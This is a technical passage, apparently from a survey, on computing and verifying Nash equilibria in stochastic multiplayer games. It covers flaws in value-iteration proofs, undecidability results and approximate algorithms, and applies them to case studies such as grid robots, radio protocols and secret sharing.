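In the second round, the player whose turn it is gets 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 by continuing, which is better than the 0.25 from stopping. In the third, continuing gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so stopping is better. The third round has the same payoffs as the first, so the pattern repeats forever. Only one player has a choice in each state and its best action is always unique, so neither the way the program selects among equilibria nor shared signals would change the result.

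The strategies from the last round are never close to an equilibrium:

| Number of rounds computed | Profile | Payoffs when player 1 moves first | Player 1's best deviation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | both always stop | 0.25, 0.75 | continue, which gives 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Even | both always continue | 0, 0 | stop, which gives 0.25 | 0.25 |

The payoffs alternate in this way for any chance of ending between 0 and 2/3, not just 0.2. Above 2/3, continuing is so risky that the player to move always stops.

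The game does have memoryless equilibria, as every stopping game does. In one, player 1 always stops and player 2 always continues. In another, the roles are reversed. If player 1 moves first, these equilibria have payoffs (0.25, 0.75) and (0.6, 0.2). The highest sum is therefore 1, but after an even number of rounds the program computes a sum of 0.8. It would judge a formula that requires a sum of at least 0.9 to be true or false depending on when the computation ended. In this game the sum also alternates, so the program's convergence test would never succeed and the user would at least notice that something was wrong.

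### Where the correctness proof fails

The example contradicts two results in Kwiatkowska and colleagues' 2020 paper. Proposition 1 states that, under their assumptions, the payoffs computed by value iteration converge. Theorem 2 states that, for any ε > 0, the strategies that the program returns after enough rounds form a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium with the best sum. In the game above, the payoffs don't converge, and some player can always gain at least 0.25 by deviating.

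Most of the proof is sound. It uses the cut-off argument described earlier, in which n rounds of computation solve a version of the game that ends after n moves. For large n, the payoffs of this shorter game are close to those of the full game under every profile. The authors then treat each shorter game as a one-shot game in which a player's action is a complete strategy. These one-shot games converge, and the authors conclude that the payoffs of the selected equilibria converge too.

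This last step does not follow. If the selected equilibria converge, their limit is an equilibrium of the limiting game, but they need not converge. In one example, only player 1 has a choice, between left and right. Player 2 gets 1 if player 1 goes right and 0 otherwise. In the nth game, player 1 gets 0 for left, and for right gets 1/n if n is even and −1/n if n is odd. As n grows, the games converge to one in which player 1 is indifferent. But player 1 goes right for every even n and left for every odd n, so player 2's payoff alternates between 1 and 0.

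Theorem 2 relies on Proposition 1 to show that the strategies from the last round agree with those from earlier rounds for long enough. Without this, the argument fails for strategies that stay the same throughout play, but it still works for strategies that depend on the number of moves made. If the players follow the plan for the n-move game, using the choice for n moves left, then for n − 1 moves left, and so on, a player can gain by deviating only if play lasts more than n moves. In the game above, the gain is at most 0.75 × 0.8ⁿ, which is less than 0.01 for n = 20.

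The players can follow the alternating pattern forever. Whoever moves first always stops and the other always continues, which is one of the exact equilibria above. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman described such behaviour in 2005 for discounted games with separate payoffs, where value iteration may cycle. They proposed treating the cycle as the solution and called it a cyclic equilibrium.

He and Parker rely on the 2020 proofs to show that their method is correct. For goals without a step bound, they also take the strategies from the last round, so their extension has the same problem.

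### Checking a computed profile

A user can check the returned strategies by fixing one player's strategy at a time and computing the other's best payoff in the resulting Markov decision process. Kwiatkowska and colleagues did this for all their case studies with goals without a step bound, and found that no player could gain by changing strategy. The gap in the proof therefore doesn't affect those strategies, although the check doesn't rule out another equilibrium with a higher sum.

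It also helps to track each player's payoff instead of the sum. Suppose that no payoff in any state changed by more than δ in the last round, and let L be the largest expected number of moves under any profile. Each move adds an error of at most δ, so the profile's true payoffs are within δL of the computed ones, and so are the payoffs from the best deviations. No player can therefore gain more than 2δL by deviating. In the game above, L is 5, so if no payoff had changed by more than 0.001, no player could gain more than 0.01.

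If the payoffs keep alternating, the user can set a step bound, for which the method is exact, but the answer may depend on the bound. In the alternating game, the best sum is 1 when the number of moves is odd and 0.8 when it is even. Alternatively, the program can keep a set of possible payoffs for each state instead of a single pair, so that it doesn't have to choose an equilibrium in every round.

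## Deciding whether an equilibrium with given payoffs exists

PRISM-games looks for the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, but a designer may care about each player separately. For example, is there an equilibrium in which robot 1 reaches its goal with probability at least 0.9 and robot 2 with probability at least 0.8? This is a constrained existence problem. Its input is a game with an initial state s₀ and, for each player i, a lower bound xᵢ and an upper bound yᵢ. The question is whether the game has a Nash equilibrium σ with

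xᵢ ≤ uᵢ(σ, s₀) ≤ yᵢ for every player i,

where the strategies may randomise and may depend on the whole history.

In the alternating game from the previous section, a player who stops gets 1/4 and gives the other 3/4, and each decision to continue ends the game with probability 0.2 and pays nothing. When player 1 moves first, two of the equilibria have payoffs (0.25, 0.75) and (0.6, 0.2). If we want player 2 to get between 0.3 and 0.4, neither of these fits, but there is another equilibrium in which each player stops with probability 9/44, about 0.20, on every turn. Both players are then indifferent between stopping and continuing, and the payoffs are (0.25, 0.3125). A search for the equilibrium with the highest total payoff would not find this one.

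### A game that simulates a computer

Ummels and Wojtczak (2011) proved in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* that no algorithm solves the constrained existence problem for all games. Their proof uses two-counter machines, which have finitely many states and two counters that hold whole numbers. In each state, the machine either adds 1 to a counter, or tests whether a counter is 0 and subtracts 1 if it is not. Then it moves to another state. These machines can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, so no algorithm can tell for every machine whether it runs forever.

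Ummels and Wojtczak turn each machine into a ten-player turn-based game. The game has an equilibrium in which player 0 wins with probability 1 if and only if the machine runs forever. The only payoff bound they need is therefore that player 0 gets 1.

Play follows the machine step by step. At each step, chance continues to the next step with probability 1/2 and otherwise picks one of the counters, with probability 1/4 each. Player 0 then has to show the value i of that counter by leaving through a marked exit with probability 2⁻ⁱ, which is 1 for a counter at 0 and 1/8 for a counter at 3. The game then ends.

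Player 0 could lie about the counters, so each counter has two watchers, A and B. Whenever play ends with a test of that counter, either A or B wins, so their expected payoffs add up to 1/2, the probability that play ends with such a test. At the start of a step, A can quit for a payoff of 1/3 and B for a payoff of 1/6, and player 0 loses if either of them quits. For player 0 to win with probability 1, neither may quit, so A must expect at least 1/3 and B at least 1/6. Since the two payoffs add up to 1/2, A expects exactly 1/3 and B exactly 1/6.

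These exact payoffs force player 0 to update the counters correctly. With probability 1/4, play gets through both this step and the next, and A must then expect 1/3 again. The tests in the two steps must therefore contribute 1/3 − 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 to A's payoff. Suppose that the machine adds 1 to the counter between the two steps, and that player 0 would use the marked exit with probability c in the first test and c′ in the second. The winners at the exits are such that the tests contribute

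1/4 − c/16 + c′/8.

This equals 1/4 only if c′ = c/2, which is the correct update when the counter increases by 1. The condition becomes c′ = 2c when the counter decreases by 1, and c′ = c when it doesn't change.

Player 1 chooses the machine's next move after a test for 0. If player 1 subtracts from a counter at 0, then c is 1 and c′ would have to be 2, which is impossible. If player 1 claims that a counter at 3 is at 0, then c would have to be 1, but it is 1/8. In the equilibrium that Ummels and Wojtczak construct, a watcher quits after any such false move and player 1 gets nothing.

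A watcher's payoff depends on two consecutive steps, so each step needs its own watchers, and two sets of watchers can take turns. Each set has two watchers for each of the two counters, so there are eight watchers in total. Together with players 0 and 1, the game has ten players.

At every step the game ends with probability at least 1/2, whatever the players do. Henzinger and Thejaswini conclude that the problem is undecidable even for stopping games, and add that the proof adapts easily to subgame-perfect equilibria.

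Although play lasts only two steps on average, player 0 may need unlimited memory. If the machine adds 1 to a counter forever, player 0 has to use the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, one for each step, which no finite-memory strategy can do. Ummels and Wojtczak show that the problem remains undecidable when all players are restricted to finite memory, at least with 14 players. A program could list all finite-memory profiles without randomised choices and check each one. It would eventually find a suitable equilibrium if there is one, but would otherwise search forever.

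### Whether any equilibrium exists at all

Without payoff bounds, the question is trivial for stopping games because every such game has an equilibrium. Bouyer and colleagues cite their own earlier result that it is undecidable for games that may go on forever, even with three players.

The proofs use the zero-sum version of the game of the snowball and the road, with rewards of 1 and −1, which has no exact equilibrium. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2011) combines it with a version of the machine game in which player 0's highest possible payoff is 0. In a new first state, player 0 chooses between the machine game and a snowball game between two other players, where player 0 always gets 0. No equilibrium can enter the snowball game with positive probability, because at least one of its two players could always gain by deviating. Player 0 must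 therefore choose the machine game, which is a best reply only if it also gives player 0 a payoff of 0. So the combined game has an equilibrium exactly when the machine runs forever.

The undecidability results rest on different assumptions:

| Undecidable question | Players | Chance moves | Must play end? | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an equilibrium with given payoffs? | 10 | yes | yes | a payoff bound for one player |
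| The same | 14 | no | no | randomised strategies |
| Is there any equilibrium? | 14 | no | no | simultaneous moves, negative rewards |
| The same | 3 | no | no | as above, and players see the states but not each other's actions |

The machine game without chance has four more players, whose option to quit forces player 0 to toss fair coins in place of the chance moves. Such a game cannot be a stopping game. A stopping game without chance moves has no loops among its non-terminal states, so play lasts at most N moves, where N is the number of those states, and an algorithm can work through all the histories.

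The proof for plain existence needs negative rewards because every known game without an equilibrium has at least one negative terminal reward. According to *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2026), it is still open whether every two-player game with reachability objectives has an exact equilibrium.

The constrained problem is decidable under some restrictions. If there are no chance moves and no randomised choices, a profile produces a single path, so a program can try each terminal state and check that the other players could punish anyone who left the path to it. Ummels and Wojtczak do this in polynomial time for games with terminal rewards. The problem is also decidable for turn-based games if the bounds require each player to either win or lose with probability 1. The ten-player game does not meet this condition, because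 its watchers win with probabilities of 1/3 and 1/6.

### Memoryless equilibria

If the players may use only memoryless strategies, a finite number of unknowns describes a profile, and the problem becomes a system of equations and inequalities. The following version is for stopping games. Let αᵢ(s, b) be the probability with which player i plays action b in state s, let zᵢ(s) be player i's payoff from s, and let rᵢ(s) be an upper bound on what player i could get from s by deviating. The conditions are:

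- For each player and state, the probabilities αᵢ(s, b) are at least 0 and add up to 1.
- In a terminal state, zᵢ and rᵢ both equal player i's reward.
- In any other state, zᵢ(s) is the average of zᵢ over the next states when everyone follows α.
- For every action b of player i, rᵢ(s) is at least the average of rᵢ over the next states when player i plays b and the others follow α.
- At the start, rᵢ(s₀) ≤ zᵢ(s₀) and xᵢ ≤ zᵢ(s₀) ≤ yᵢ.

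The system has a solution exactly when a suitable memoryless equilibrium exists. For the alternating game and the bounds from the start of this section, one solution sets both stopping probabilities to 9/44. Since all the conditions are polynomial, the problem is in ∃ℝ and can be solved in polynomial space. The same method works for strategies with a fixed number k of memory states if the modeller adds the memory to the state graph.

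The problem is still NP-hard, even for turn-based games with two players. Ummels and Wojtczak also construct a small four-player game with a transition probability p, in which player 3 can get at most √p in any memoryless equilibrium where player 0 wins with probability 1. They combine several such games to show that the problem is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots.

For turn-based games, the exact problem is as hard as any in ∃ℝ, but Henzinger and Thejaswini cite a 2025 result that puts an approximate version in NP with an NP oracle. Whenever an exact memoryless equilibrium meets the payoff bounds, the algorithm must find a memoryless ε-equilibrium that meets them up to ε. In that case, there is also an exact memoryless equilibrium whose positive probabilities all lie above a doubly exponentially small bound, and floating-point numbers can represent it compactly. Some games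 require probabilities that small, so this kind of proof cannot avoid them.

Henzinger and Thejaswini object that memoryless play makes little sense for a robot, because the robot would have to behave the same way every time it returned to a place. A modeller can add the necessary memory to the graph, but this may make the graph much larger.

Memoryless strategies can also fail to achieve the payoffs that a designer wants, even in a game that ends within three moves. In an example from Ummels and Wojtczak, players 1 and 2 move one after the other, and each can divert play to a state where player 0 gets nothing and has to choose which of the two gets 1. If neither diverts play, player 0 gets 1 and they get nothing. Player 0 can deter both of them by planning to reward whichever player did not divert play. A memoryless player 0 cannot know who diverted play, so whatever mixture player 0 chooses,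 at least one of the two has a chance of being rewarded and will divert play. Player 0 therefore gets 1 in some equilibrium, but never in a memoryless one.

### An approximate answer for stopping games

The undecidability proof depends on exact payoffs at steps the game rarely reaches. In the ten-player game, play reaches the seventh step with probability at most 1/64, and quitting there is worth at most 1/3 to a watcher. A watcher who ignores all errors from then on therefore gives up less than 0.006. If the equilibrium condition allows gains this small, the watchers no longer force player 0 to run the machine correctly forever.

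In July 2026, Henzinger and Thejaswini used this kind of tolerance in the first algorithm for stopping games that puts no restriction on the players' memory. It solves a promise problem, which means that the input must satisfy one of two descriptions and the algorithm has to say which:

- The game has an exact equilibrium within the payoff bounds.
- The game does not even have an ε-equilibrium within the bounds when we widen them by ε on each side.

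A user normally can't tell whether a game satisfies this promise. Even if it doesn't, "yes" means that an ε-equilibrium exists within the widened bounds, and "no" means that no exact equilibrium exists within the original ones. A "yes" can therefore be misleading. In the earlier one-shot game where defecting earns only 0.01, the algorithm with ε = 0.01 may answer "yes" if we ask for a payoff of 1 for each player, although the only exact equilibrium gives each player 0.01.

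Suppose the players follow an exact equilibrium for K blocks of N moves and then switch to any memoryless profile. By the bound from the section on terminal states, play reaches the switch with probability at most (1 − pᴺ)ᴷ, where p is the smallest positive transition probability. If all rewards lie between −R and R, the algorithm uses the smallest K for which this bound is at most ε/(8R). The switch then changes each player's payoff, and the payoff from any deviation, by at most ε/4. So the new profile is an ε/2-equilibrium with almost the same payoffs.

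For a game with 10 non-terminal states, p = 1/2, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, pᴺ is 1/1024. We need (1023/1024)ᴷ ≤ 0.0125, which first holds for K = 4,486, so the worst-case horizon is 44,860 moves. If every move had a probability of 1/2 of ending the game, seven moves would be enough. A program could often find a much shorter horizon by treating the players as a single player and computing that player's highest probability of keeping the game going for n moves.

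**Describing a profile by a few numbers.** A profile that depends on everything that happened in 44,860 moves is too large to write down, so the algorithm keeps only two numbers for each player, the payoff when everyone follows the profile and the highest payoff the player could get by deviating. Henzinger and Thejaswini call these numbers the profile's characteristic vector. The profile is an ε-equilibrium exactly when no player's deviation payoff exceeds their payoff from following the profile by more than ε.

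In the alternating game with player 1 moving first, suppose both players always continue. Then both payoffs are 0. Player 1 could get 0.25 by stopping at once, and player 2 could get 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 by stopping on its first turn. The characteristic vector consists of (0, 0.25) for player 1 and (0, 0.2) for player 2, so this profile is only a 0.25-equilibrium.

The program can compute these vectors backwards. A profile that starts in state s consists of the players' mixtures for the first move and a continuation for each joint action a and next state w. If player i's numbers in that continuation are z(a, w) and r(a, w), its numbers in s are

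zᵢ = Σₐ P(a) · Σ_w δ(s, a)(w) · z(a, w),

rᵢ = max over b of Σ P(a₋ᵢ) · Σ_w δ(s, (b, a₋ᵢ))(w) · r((b, a₋ᵢ), w),

where P is the probability that the players' mixtures give to the actions, and the first sum in the second line runs over the other players' actions a₋ᵢ. The continuation may depend on the joint action, so the players can plan to punish a deviator. It doesn't have to be an equilibrium itself, because a Nash equilibrium may rely on threats that nobody would carry out.

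The program keeps the characteristic vectors of all profiles, whether or not they are equilibria, and applies the equilibrium condition only at the end. It therefore avoids choosing one equilibrium per state, which made value iteration oscillate in the previous section.

There are infinitely many vectors, so the program divides the vector space into small cubes. For each state, it first marks every cube that contains the vector of a memoryless profile. In each later round, it marks a cube if some mixture, combined with vectors from cubes marked in the previous round, gives a vector inside it. Checking whether such a mixture and vectors exist is a question about real numbers of the kind that defines ∃ℝ. After at most KN rounds, the program looks for a marked cube at the start state that contains a vector within ε/2 of the payoff bounds whose deviation payoffs are at most ε/2 above its ordinary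 payoffs.

Marking a whole cube instead of one vector introduces an error, and these errors add up over the rounds, so the cubes must be small. The paper's cubes are slightly too large. Their size allows for only K rounds of error, but the computation may take KN rounds, and the proof omits one rounding error when it compares a player's payoff with the deviation payoff. Making the sides about 2N times shorter fixes both problems.

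In the example with a horizon of 44,860 moves, the algorithm would need more than 10²⁶ cubes for each state with two players. That is too many to run it on this game as it stands, but the algorithm's existence proves that the approximate problem is decidable.

Henzinger and Thejaswini show that the running time is exponential in the size of the game. The number of cubes grows with a power of 1/ε. With two players, an ε ten times smaller requires more than 10,000 times as many cubes. Henzinger and Thejaswini describe the running time as polynomial in the number of digits of ε, but this is true of the horizon, not of the number of cubes.

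The approximate problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, even for turn-based stopping games. The proof uses logical formulas such as "for some x₁, for all x₂, for some x₃, every clause is true", where a clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. A player called Eve sets the "for some" variables, and chance sets the others. Each setting, such as "x₂ is true", has its own player, who may leave when play reaches it. Leaving pays Eve 0 and everyone else 1. At the end, chance picks a clause, and Eve names one of its alternatives as true. Everyone then gets 1, except the player of the opposite setting, who gets 0. If Eve lies, play has already passed through the opposite setting, and its player would have done better to leave. So Eve can get 1 in an equilibrium exactly when the formula is true.

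The ε in this proof shrinks exponentially with the number of variables, so the proof doesn't show that the problem is hard for a fixed tolerance such as 0.1. It is not known whether polynomial memory is enough to solve the approximate problem. For games that may go on forever, it is not even known whether the problem is decidable.

### Players who look only at the best or worst case

Henzinger and Thejaswini also give an exact algorithm for extreme risk-sensitive equilibria, in which each player is either a pessimist or an optimist. A pessimist judges a profile by the lowest payoff that has positive probability, and an optimist by the highest. If a radio user's message gets through with probability 0.8, for a payoff of 1, and the payoff is otherwise 0, a pessimist values this at 0 and an optimist at 1. The profile is an equilibrium if no player can improve their own value by deviating alone.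 When the goal is to reach a target, a pessimist cares only whether the probability of reaching it is 1, and an optimist only whether it is positive.

For these players, the constrained existence problem in stopping games is NP-complete. The ten-player proof does not work here because it encodes the counters as exact probabilities, and these players care only about which outcomes are possible.

The problem is in NP because the players need little memory. Suppose a pessimist's value must be exactly 1. Whatever this player does, some outcome of at most 1 must remain possible, or the player would deviate. The other players therefore have to remember for whom they must still keep such an outcome possible, and whether they must punish anyone for deviating. In a game with n players whose description has size G, n + (n² + 1)·G memory states are enough. A profile of that size is a short certificate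 that a graph search can check in polynomial time.

To punish a deviator, the other players may have to randomise without a shared coin. The two guards from the earlier example hold the attacked door less often with separate coins, but this makes no difference to a pessimistic attacker, because the attack can fail either way. Recent results show that separate memoryless strategies are enough for this kind of punishment in general.

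The drawback is that these players treat a risk of one in a million like a risk of one in two. Henzinger and Thejaswini call this a strong idealisation. They suggest studying players who ignore bad outcomes whose probability is below a chosen threshold, but it is an open question whether the problem is decidable for such players.

### Checking a profile that someone supplies

A program can check a given memoryless profile in polynomial time if the game is written out in full. It computes each player's payoff and the best payoff that player could get by deviating, which is the value of a Markov decision process. Checking takes more work when the description is compact. Rajasekaran and Vardi study games whose fixed number of rounds is written in binary, so 20 digits can represent a million rounds. Each player has a reachability objective and a finite-memory strategy, and 20 players with two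 memory states each have about a million combinations of memory states.

Finding some equilibrium in such a game takes exponential time by backward induction, and an equilibrium always exists. One might expect checking to be easier, but that depends on the type of equilibrium:

| | Checking a given profile | Finding one |
|---|---|---|
| **Subgame-perfect equilibrium, fixed number of rounds** | polynomial memory | exponential time |
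| **Nash equilibrium, fixed number of rounds** | exponential time, and no faster in general | exponential time |
| **Nash equilibrium with payoff bounds, finite memory, no limit on rounds** | always possible | undecidable |

Subgame perfection is, surprisingly, easier to check than Nash equilibrium, although it is the stricter condition. With a fixed number of rounds, a profile is subgame-perfect exactly when no player can gain by changing a single action after a single history. A checker can test these changes one at a time, and each test compares payoffs under fixed strategies. For a Nash equilibrium, a player's gain from such a change may not matter, because play may never reach that history, as in the signing game. The checker therefore has to work out a player's best reply to the whole profile, one round after another. Rajasekaran and Vardi attribute the difference to these steps, which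 a program cannot carry out in parallel.

Their model also requires every probability in a strategy to have a fixed number of binary digits. This excludes the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, because 1/3 has infinitely many. If the players round their probabilities, one of them can gain slightly by deviating, so a checker for exact equilibria will reject the rounded profile.

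## What the checker found in modelled systems

The undecidability results concern all possible games at once, whereas a designer usually has one game to check. Kwiatkowska and colleagues have applied PRISM-games to about ten models of robots, networks and markets. In every model, something has to end the game or settle the players' payoffs, and sometimes the modellers had to build this in. These are six of the models:

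| Model | Players | Aim | What settles play | States in a large version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots on a grid | 2 | reach the opposite corner without a crash | arrival or crash | 330,626 |
| ALOHA radio protocol | 3, two of them in a coalition | send a packet in time | deadline | 2,237,981 |
| User-centric network | 7 | get services without paying | the user finishes | 714,849 |
| Secret sharing | 3 | learn a secret, preferably alone | everyone learns it, or someone cheats | 17,017 |
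| Public good game | 3 to 5 | end with the most capital | fixed number of months | 399,980 |
| Power control | 2 or 3 | transmit well | empty battery | 42,156 |

Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention that they modified some of their models to meet Assumptions 2 and 3, which their method for equilibria requires.

### Two robots that swap corners

Two robots start in opposite corners of a square grid, and each has the goal of reaching the other's corner without the two sharing a cell. In every step, each robot moves one cell towards its goal, horizontally, vertically or diagonally. With probability 0.25, an obstacle makes it veer into a neighbouring direction. The robots cannot stand still, so each is certain to arrive or crash eventually, and the game meets Assumption 2. With an action for standing still, they might wait for each other forever.

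If robot 2 tries only to stop robot 1 from arriving safely, robot 1 can still guarantee a safe arrival with probability 0.9116 on a 5-by-5 grid, 0.9392 on a 10-by-10 grid and 0.9581 on a 20-by-20 grid. In the welfare-optimal equilibrium, both robots arrive safely with probability 1 on every grid from 4-by-4 upwards, so they must have routes on which no obstacle can bring them together. The guarantee is lower because it covers the case where robot 2 gives up its own journey to cause a crash.

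With a deadline, the robots have fewer ways to avoid each other. On a grid with side l, the shortest journey takes l − 1 steps and follows the diagonal. If l is odd, the two diagonal routes meet in the central cell. On a 3-by-3 grid, robots taking these routes are both in that cell after one step with probability 0.75², or about 0.56.

If the deadline is slightly later, one robot takes the diagonal and the other goes round. Both taking the same route is not an equilibrium, because if both took the diagonal, either would do better to avoid the likely crash, and if both went round, either could save time on the diagonal. The two identical robots therefore have different chances of success, and swapping their roles gives another equilibrium that is just as good.

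### Radio users with a deadline

In the ALOHA model, three users each have one packet to send. A packet sent alone gets through with probability q, and if k users transmit in the same slot, each succeeds with probability q/k. After a failure, a user waits for a random number of slots, and the range of possible waits doubles with each failure up to a limit. Users 2 and 3 act as one player, and each side wants to finish within D slots. By slot D, each side has either met the deadline or missed it, whatever the users do.

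The users take turns when D is large, or when q is so high that they rarely need a second attempt. When time is short, one user transmits first, and if that attempt fails, both users transmit at once, as in the last round of the radio game with a deadline.

In He and Parker's results for a deadline of 8 slots, the two sides' probabilities of success add up to 1.98 out of 2 if the range of waits can double at most twice. Users 2 and 3 can guarantee a 0.94 probability of success even if user 1 only wants to stop them.

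In a related model, the equilibrium value implies that the users take turns. Three users each have enough energy for four transmissions, and a lone transmission succeeds with probability 0.95. User 1 has to send four messages and the other two have to send eight between them, so every transmission must succeed. If no two users ever transmit at the same time, user 1 succeeds with probability 0.95⁴ and the other two with probability 0.95⁸. These add up to 1.48, the sum that He and Parker list for the equilibrium.

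### A user who should finish

In the user-centric network, three providers sell services and share information about whether the user pays. The providers lower the user's trust score after each unpaid service. The model has seven players: one for the user's dealings with each provider, one for buying services directly at full price, and one for each provider. The checker computes how many services the user can get without paying, whatever the providers do, so the result is a guarantee and not an equilibrium.

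The reward accumulates until the user has finished. A path that never reaches the target has infinite reward, so the user's best strategy would be to request nothing forever. Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore made all the rewards negative and computed the minimum, which still maximises the number of unpaid services but makes never finishing the worst outcome. With negative rewards, however, the game has to meet Assumption 1.

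The user gets more unpaid services in this model than in an earlier turn-based one, because it can now request services from several providers before they tell one another that it hasn't paid. A harsher penalty reduces the number of unpaid services.

Simultaneous moves also help the investors in the earlier stock-market example. Over three months, an investor who faces a hostile market and a hostile rival can guarantee an expected profit of 3.75 if the players take turns. The investor does this by investing in the first month, when the market cannot bar anyone. If everyone moves at once, the guaranteed expected profit rises to about 4.33. The investor then invests in the first month with probability about 0.49, so the rival cannot be sure of cashing in at the same time and reducing the investor's profit.

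### Secrets and shared investments

The secret-sharing model needs three separate players, so the version of rPATL with two coalitions could not analyse it. In a protocol by Halpern and Teague, each of three agents holds one share of a secret and needs all three to reconstruct it. In each round, every agent tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α, and an agent whose coin lands heads is supposed to send its share to the others. The agents then reveal their coins. If nobody has cheated and some shares are still missing, they start again with new shares.

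Each agent gets 1 if all three learn the secret, 1.5 if it is one of two who do, 2 if it alone does, and 0 if nobody does. Cheating means keeping one's share after tossing heads. According to Halpern and Teague's analysis, a rational agent among two honest ones gains by cheating only if

2α² / (α² + (1 − α)²) > 1,

where α² is the probability that both of the others toss heads and (1 − α)² the probability that both toss tails. The left-hand side is about 0.31 for α = 0.3 and 1.88 for α = 0.8, and it exceeds 1 when α is greater than 0.5. The equilibria that Kwiatkowska and colleagues computed have the same threshold. If one of the other agents is faulty and fails with probability 0.2, the rational agent already cheats when α is above 0.4.

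Even without a limit on the number of rounds, this game ends with probability 1 if nobody is faulty. Whenever all three coins land heads, either everyone learns the secret or someone cheats, so each round ends the game with probability at least α³. For α = 0.3, this bound is 0.027, and honest agents would still be playing after ten rounds with probability 0.76 and after a hundred with probability 0.06.

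A limit on the number of rounds changes the result when α is small. Kwiatkowska and colleagues find that with α = 0.3 and a low limit, a rational agent has an incentive to cheat even if the others are honest, because the game may stop before anyone learns the secret. This incentive weakens and then disappears as the limit increases.

In the repeated version of the public good game, three players start with 5 euros each and can invest none, half or all of their capital in each of three months. The game needs no stopping assumption because the number of months is fixed. If the players act separately, they invest nothing when the factor f is at most 2. When f is 3, they invest everything every month, and each finishes with 5 × 3³ = 135 euros.

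If players 2 and 3 form a coalition, they start investing at lower values of f, as in the one-round game, and player 1 invests nothing in the last month. At higher values of f, the coalition invests less to force player 1 to contribute, and player 1's final capital drops. A modeller limited to two coalitions would have to group two of the players, and so would get these results even if the real players act alone.

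### When the players share a coin

In the power control model, two phones can each raise their signal power. More power improves a phone's own transmission but uses more energy and interferes with the other phone. An attempt to raise the power fails with probability 0.2. Each user wants the best total transmission quality before the phone's battery is empty, which is the terminal condition.

In the welfare-optimal equilibrium, the phones wait until their batteries are almost empty. One then tries to raise its power. If it succeeds, its battery runs out, and the other phone can raise its power in the next step without interference. The phone that goes first gets a different reward from the other. In the socially fair correlated equilibrium that Kwiatkowska and colleagues computed, a shared coin toss decides which phone goes first, so the two expected rewards are equal.

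With three phones, a signal can also increase the total. Without one, each user has to decide at random whether to raise their phone's power after a failed attempt, and two may do so together. A signal can indicate which user goes next, so at most one phone raises its power at a time.

In the ALOHA model without a deadline, each user wants to minimise the expected time until its packet gets through. In the cost-optimal equilibrium the users queue, and the first has the shortest expected time. A signal doesn't improve the total, but it can make the expected times equal. The signal first picks a user at random, and later favours those who have had fewer chances to transmit. Equalising the times this way changes the total by less than 2 per cent. Two users can also have equal times without a signal, but the total then changes by more.

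### When the probabilities are uncertain

All these results depend on the probabilities in the model, such as the 0.25 for the robots' obstacles, which may be only approximate if they were estimated from data. In He and Parker's robust games, each transition probability lies in an interval. The interval cannot include 0 unless the transition is impossible, so every version of the game has the same possible transitions. The graph check for whether play must end therefore gives the same answer in every version.

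An imaginary player called nature, which He and Parker assume is hostile, chooses the probabilities separately for each state and joint action. If two sides have opposed goals, nature works against the side whose guarantee we want. If the players look for an equilibrium, it minimises the sum of their payoffs. Letting the players choose the probabilities instead gives a best case, but if they have separate goals, it would be unclear which player should choose.

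He and Parker add an extra state after every joint action, in which nature chooses the distribution over next states. They then merge nature with the opponent, which gives an ordinary two-player game with the same value. The program doesn't have to build this larger game. For each joint action, it finds the worst distribution the intervals allow by moving as much probability as possible to the next states with the lowest values. It then solves the matrix game as usual.

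In the radio game where user 2 tries to block user 1, with n rounds left, user 1 succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2/n if q is 0.8. If q can be anything from 0.79 to 0.81, the worst case for user 1 is 0.79, which lowers the probability to 1 − 0.21/n.

**Equilibria.** A robust equilibrium must be an equilibrium for every choice of probabilities. One may not exist, even if the game has an equilibrium for each choice. In an example from the paper, player 2 has two actions, which reach the target with probabilities p and q. If p may be greater or less than q, neither action is always best. If both probabilities lie between 0.4 and 0.6, choosing by coin toss makes player 2 at most 0.1 less likely to reach the target than choosing the better action, and no other strategy has a smaller worst-case loss. So there is a robust 0.1-equilibrium, but none with a smaller tolerance.

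To find robust equilibria, He and Parker treat nature as a third player that minimises the total. Every robust equilibrium is an equilibrium of this three-player game, but some equilibria of the game are not robust, because the probabilities that minimise the total may not be those that give a player the most to gain by deviating. The program therefore computes the most each player could gain by deviating from each candidate under any allowed probabilities, and discards the candidate if any player's gain exceeds the tolerance. If no candidate remains in some state, the computation stops without an answer.

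In most of their experiments, He and Parker allowed every probability to vary by 0.01 in either direction. These are some of the guaranteed probabilities of success:

| Model | Exact probabilities | Uncertain probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 crosses a 4-by-4 grid within 4 steps | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Robot 1 crosses an 8-by-8 grid within 8 steps | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Robot 1 crosses a 12-by-12 grid within 12 steps | 0.52 | 0.42 |
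| A radio user gets at least half of its messages past a jammer in 12 slots | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Small errors accumulate over many steps, so on the largest grid an uncertainty of 0.01 makes robot 1's result a tenth worse. When each of two robots has to minimise its expected number of steps, He and Parker find no robust equilibrium. This is probably because several routes are almost equally fast, so a small change in the probabilities changes which one is best.

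Some of the other published values appear to be wrong. Uncertainty should raise the guaranteed value when the named player wants it to be low. But adding uncertainty lowers robot 1's guaranteed expected number of steps on the 4-by-4 grid from 4.55 to 4.39, and a defender's expected damage over 25 rounds of attacks from 14.58 to 14.23. The program seems to have chosen probabilities that help the named player, so these values are best cases, not guarantees.

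In the model where the equilibrium sum is 0.95⁴ + 0.95⁸ = 1.48, the worst case for an uncertainty of 0.01 is at most 0.94⁴ + 0.94⁸ = 1.39, but He and Parker list it as 1.48. For the 12-by-12 grid with 12 steps and exact probabilities, they list an equilibrium sum of 0.49 for the two robots. Robot 1 alone can guarantee 0.52, and no equilibrium gives a player less than it can guarantee, so 0.49 and 0.52 cannot belong to the same game.

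### Whether real agents would play this way

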